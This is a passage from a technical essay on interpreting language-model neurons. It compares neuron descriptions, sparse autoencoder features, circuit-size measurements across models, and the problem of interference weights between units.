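share recovered = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that could be undone

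The simulated activations recovered 73% of the loss increase that restoring activations can undo. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring activations can undo at most 0.008 of that, recovering 73% means undoing about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase.

This is a more meaningful measure than a correlation, which treats every token alike, because a wrong guess lowers the score most where the model relies on the neuron and not at all where it has no effect. The result would be even more impressive if a constant, such as the neuron's average strong activation, recovered much less. Otherwise, some of the recovery comes from knowing roughly how active the neuron is rather than which tokens activate it.

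But the measure doesn't test whether the description explains the neuron's effect on the output. The simulator supplies only the activation, which the model then multiplies by the neuron's real output vector. A perfect description of the texts that activate the "John" neuron could therefore undo all the damage without mentioning "John".

Tigges and colleagues also had a model use the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions are therefore unlikely to be badly wrong, but they may be incomplete, because a description can be enough to write one successful text without covering everything else that activates the neuron.

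### One description or several?

A single description may not suit a neuron that responds to several things, since the explainer has to choose one or write something vague. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a model list every condition that might plausibly make the neuron fire, group the similar ones, and describe each group separately. The model then revises each description over about five rounds, using the previous round's score as feedback.

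| model | meanings per neuron | average score before revision | after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model. Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every case. This gain shows that feedback helps, but not whether splitting does, because the versions before and after revision used the same groups.

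The counts of meanings also need care. Liu and colleagues group conditions by the similarity of their wording, after deliberately asking for a broad list. Tigges and colleagues' modes, by contrast, depend on which parts of the model cause a firing and which parts use it. Five meanings in the first sense could be one mode in the second, so the Llama figures don't contradict the finding that most neurons have a single dominant mode. (That finding also concerns a different model.)

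The meanings might also be visible in the weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, present a method called ROTATE that looks for them without running any text through the model. It starts by multiplying one of the neuron's weight vectors by the unembedding, which gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector strongly affects a few tokens and barely touches the rest, these numbers have a high kurtosis:

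kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Here z is the number for one token. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one token in 1,000 has the value 1 and the others 0, the kurtosis is about 1,000. ROTATE searches for vocabulary channels, which are directions close to the neuron's own vector that have a higher kurtosis. After finding a channel, it excludes the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times in all.

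Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether texts that fit a channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts. In two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 71% and 58% of the channels passed, compared with 49% and 46% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than half passed. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights suppressed the matching activations and left the others largely unchanged. This is evidence that the channels are real parts of the neuron.

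Combining a neuron's channel descriptions produced an account that beat descriptions like Choi and colleagues' two to three times as often as it lost to them. The search for channels uses no data, but the model that wrote the descriptions also saw the passages that best matched each channel. The method also assumes that a neuron's weights align with words, and Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where this is closest to true.

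### Descriptions on strange text

ROTATE skips "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that the model hardly saw in training, because their extreme vectors kept attracting the search. Skipping them is sensible, but it leaves the descriptions untested on inputs known to make models behave oddly. The critic testingthewaters wants Goodfire's descriptions tested on such inputs, and on gibberish and other unusual text. To test patterns learned within the prompt, for example, the critic would list observations from a randomly generated environment and ask the model to predict the next one. The critic also suggests checking whether the explanation is more informative than reading the prompt, a comparison that none of the scores above includes.

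OpenAI had raised a similar worry about its own descriptions in 2023. The descriptions record a correlation between texts and activations without explaining what produces it, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar text. Tigges and colleagues' specially written passages extend the test somewhat beyond ordinary text, but a model wrote them to fit the descriptions, so they can't reveal whether a neuron also fires where its description gives no reason to expect it.

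Some descriptions clearly predict how a neuron will respond to strange text. The neuron for "ab", "stab" and "LAB" should fire on a nonsense word that contains "ab". Other descriptions are ambiguous. Suppose a prompt defines "zorp" as Colorado and then discusses the mountains of zorp. The Colorado neuron should fire on "zorp" if it represents the state itself, but not if it detects the name. "Fires on mentions of Colorado" fits both possibilities, and no amount of ordinary text would show which is right.

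## Are neurons or learned features the better unit?

Many researchers replaced neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, hoping they would be easier to describe. In a recent comparison on English grammar, a small set of neurons accounted for a model's choices as well as a small set of features did. But the connections between units are not easy to interpret in either case.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

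An SAE takes a vector x from the model, such as the output of an MLP layer, and calculates:

feature activations f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

A feature works much like a plain neuron. It reads one direction, applies ReLU and adds a multiple of its own vector, which is a column of W_dec. The difference lies in the training. Neurons develop because they help the model predict text, whereas a typical SAE learns to minimise

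|x − x̂|² + λ × sum over features of (activation × length of the feature's vector)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x. The second charges for every active feature, and λ sets the price.

Learned features can reveal things that no single neuron represents, such as the Hebrew feature in the 2023 one-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that weights between features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons.

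However, the copy is never exact. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Most papers reported the damage as a plain change in loss, which made it look smaller. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computation is hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. SAEs developed since then may do better.

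The penalty on activity can also distort the features. Suppose that on the word "Paris" the model's vector is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "capital city" and one for "Paris". An SAE with a feature for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "Paris" feature's vector already includes the "capital city" part, its length is √2, so the penalty for the same reconstruction is only about 1.41. The "capital city" feature then isn't needed on "Paris", and may end up firing only on capitals that lack a feature of their own. Researchers call this absorption. Neurons can have similar gaps, like the "days of the week" neuron that did not fire on "Thursday", but those gaps are in the model itself, whereas the SAE's training may have created the feature's gap.

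Features can also split as an SAE gets larger. A small SAE might have one feature for Colorado, while a larger one might have separate features for its ski resorts and its politics. Neither is wrong, but the list of features depends on how many the researcher asked for. Neurons can also be more specific in larger networks, as Cammarata found with cars, but the number of neurons in a given model is fixed.

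Finally, SAEs require extra training. *Characterizing interference weights* used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder was trained on about 1.6 billion activation vectors, while the tiny model it was meant to explain was trained on only 98 million tokens. The ratio would be far lower for a large model, which is trained on trillions of tokens. But following a model through its training may require retraining the SAE repeatedly, as Arora and colleagues point out, whereas neurons can be studied at any stage without extra training.

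### Counting the units behind a verb

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and learned features on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence. The simplest contain just a subject, such as "The parents", which calls for "are" and not "is". Harder ones add a second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each type, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the units and 40 more to test them. The sentences in each pair differed in whether the noun the verb agrees with was singular or plural.

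They estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice of verb, kept those with the highest scores and held all the others at their averages. The units they kept form a circuit. They judged each circuit by the logit difference m, which is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one:

faithfulness = average of [m(circuit only) − m(no units)] / average of [m(whole model) − m(no units)]

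completeness = average of [m(all but the circuit) − m(no units)] / average of [m(whole model) − m(no units)]

Here "no units" means that every unit of the type being tested is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference by itself. Its completeness, despite the name, is 0, because nothing is left of the preference without it. Here is an invented circuit:

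| units working normally | logit difference |
|---|---|
| all | 5.0 |
| none | 1.0 |
| only the circuit | 4.6 |
| all but the circuit | 1.2 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and its completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. If the logit difference without the circuit were 2.0, completeness would be 0.5. The circuit would still be nearly sufficient, but the rest of the model could produce half of the full logit difference without it.

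Most of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features over neurons came from treating MLP output coordinates as the neurons. Using the real neurons made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and neurons then did only slightly worse than SAE features.

The rest of the gap came from the method of scoring. Arora and colleagues had first used integrated gradients, the kind of step-by-step calculation that also picked out the spelling and knowledge neurons, with ten steps between the two sentences of a pair. They then switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one step. RelP holds certain quantities at the values they have on the sentence in question: the divisor in the normalisation, the attention pattern, and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. The calculation becomes simpler, and the score is

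score = (activation − activation on the partner sentence) × gradient in the simplified model

A gated neuron also multiplies two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves these gradients so that the credit adds up to 6. The simplified model serves only to choose the units, and the final tests use the original model.

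With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them using single sentences instead of pairs, which matters because most real text doesn't come in pairs.

If anything, the count favoured the SAEs, because they provided 32,768 features per layer, compared with 14,336 neurons. A circuit of features could also include the SAE's error term, which counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. But these SAEs date from 2024, and better ones might need fewer features.

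The test measures how few units are needed, not whether a person can understand them. It also compares only two verbs, so a circuit could get a perfect score while making an unrelated word more likely than either. And because the scores are averages, sentences where a circuit exaggerates the preference can offset sentences where it fails.

Still, the result changes what researchers can assume about features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*, one of the main studies to trace a model's steps with learned features, replaced the MLPs with transcoders. According to Arora and colleagues, it tested neurons only by picking the most active ones, not with the gradient-based scoring it used for features, so nobody could tell how much of its success depended on the transcoders.

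### How many neurons does ordinary text need?

Choosing between "is" and "are" is a tiny part of predicting text. Tigges and colleagues tested the whole task. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose in each layer. This raised the loss by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons are already sparse, the property SAEs are trained to produce.

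A rise of 2.9% is modest but not negligible. If the loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 7.8. Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs applies here too, because the last few hundredths of improvement in a good model's loss are the hardest to achieve.

The 92.2% figure also excludes each layer's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons, the share kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. (A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this result, with 832 of 4,608 neurons kept.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be dropped, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss.

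inneratom-ai's comparison of 23 open models used the same 2.9% limit. The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, also held in the three other families of dense models, which have no router:

| family | sizes | growth in parameters | neurons needed per token | growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
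| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A falling percentage can therefore misleadingly suggest progress. For someone who wants to explain a whole prediction, the absolute number matters more than the percentage.

The counts are upper limits because a better way of choosing neurons might reach the same loss with fewer. An activation's effect also depends on the length of the neuron's output vector and on how later layers use it, so the strongest activation is not always the most important. For example, the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B had its clearest function when its activation was small. Zeroing the discarded neurons may also increase the loss more than holding them at their average activations.

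Using the same percentage for every model may also exaggerate the growth. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, a 2.9% limit lets the small model's loss rise by 0.087 but the large model's by only 0.058. The large model also has to keep nearly all of its advantage over the small one. A useful test would be to count the neurons the 27-billion-parameter Gemma needs just to match the 270-million-parameter one, which might be far fewer than 286,000.

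The study also does not test whether each neuron has a clear function. It is evidence against the idea that a few neurons explain each prediction, but not against Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main function.

### Why 200 and 286,000 are compatible

The two numbers come from different models, but they differ mainly because of the task. In the grammar experiment, a neuron counts only if it changes the difference between the logits of two verb forms. Neurons that indicate that the text is in English, or that a verb comes next, raise both logits about equally, so the subtraction removes their contribution.

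Mean ablation makes the circuit's task even easier. If the averages come from sentences of the same type, a neuron held at its average still contributes whatever those sentences have in common. The circuit has to add only the information that varies, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. Zeroing neurons on ordinary text does not supply this shared information.

Loss on ordinary text depends on everything that affects how likely the next token is, including topic, spelling, style and facts. Suppose a model uses 1,000 narrow skills to predict a typical token, and each skill uses 200 neurons. With some overlap, the model might need 150,000 neurons in total, although each skill would use fewer than one in 2,000 of the neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher could then understand any one skill without being able to explain a complete prediction.

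If ordinary text really does involve thousands of separate considerations, a complete explanation in terms of SAE features would also be long, unless each feature could replace many neurons.

### Do outputs mean the same thing in every layer?

Researchers also moved away from neurons because a model's representations seemed to change from layer to layer. If a vector means "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, knowing what a neuron writes doesn't reveal what a later neuron reads.

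Shone and Dunlap answer this objection with experiments that move outputs between layers. For instance, one could take the usual output of the "John" neuron in layer 28, add it at layer 20, and check whether "John" still becomes more likely. The outputs kept roughly the same meanings across most layers, so Shone and Dunlap describe neurons as writing in "an approximately fixed basis".

This gives neurons a practical advantage over separate SAEs for each layer, which require researchers to first match the features in one layer to those in the next.

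But it doesn't show that neurons' meanings are more stable than those of features. Features in the residual stream are also directions, so their meanings would presumably be just as stable.

### Clear units can have confusing connections

If output vectors keep their meaning, the weights should directly show how one neuron affects another. Ignoring normalisation, the direct connection from neuron A to a later neuron B is the dot product of A's output vector and B's input vector. Researchers call this product a virtual weight because it is calculated from the model's stored weights rather than stored itself.

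But every pair of units has a virtual weight, whether or not the model uses it. Because so many units share the residual stream, the virtual weight between even unrelated units is usually not quite zero, and is sometimes large. Interference weights are virtual weights that do nothing useful or make predictions worse. If Linsefors is right that models compress the stream but not the neurons, researchers should expect to find readable units joined by connections that are often meaningless.

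Researchers at Anthropic measured the problem in August 2026 in *Characterizing interference weights*, the source of the earlier example in which "IN" supports "utions". Their one-layer model had 2.9 million parameters. They split it into tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, which gave 331 million virtual weights. They then measured two properties of these weights. A weight's helpfulness is the amount by which the loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output, for better or worse:

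effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Var(a)

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability. Suppose that one weight adds 2 to the logit of "utions", which has a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of "E", which has a probability of 0.3:

| token | added to its logit | probability | effectiveness |
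|---|---|---|---|
| utions | 2 | 0.0001 | ½ × 2² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0002 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | ½ × 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.026 |

The smaller weight has over 100 times the effect, because a large boost to an implausible token changes very little. In the real model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher who read only the largest weights could miss important connections and study useless ones.

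A unit's largest weights can be misleading even when its function is obvious. One feature fired strongly only on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive virtual weights came from positions in the text, while the weight from the line-break token itself was small. The position weights mattered little, because a second path through attention almost exactly cancelled their variation. The feature relied on information from attention that the text was code, and strong negative weights from other blank characters stopped it from firing on those. Other features were easier to interpret, such as one that responded to Chinese text, whose largest weights were helpful and made sense.

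Removing the least effective weights helps, but still leaves too many. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing the bottom 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged its predictions. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. By the study's estimate, preserving 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million for a single-layer model.

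The study attributes the number of connections left to explain more to the choice of units than to the model, and suggests that better units would probably leave fewer. It did not test neurons. Repeating the experiment with the same model's 1,024 neurons in place of the transcoder's 4,096 features would show whether neurons have fewer useful connections.

The limited evidence on neurons suggests that they have many connections too. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each agreement task and ranked the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, even though 200 neurons with all their connections intact had been almost perfectly faithful. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, over ten times its number of parameters.

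Explaining a single prompt at a time avoids most interference weights, because a unit that is inactive on the prompt has no effect through its connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that this was their main reason for tracing individual prompts. But such a trace explains only what the model did on that text. They regard interference weights as a central obstacle to the more ambitious goal of describing circuits that hold for every text. Replacing features with neurons doesn't remove this obstacle, since both act through the same crowded residual stream.
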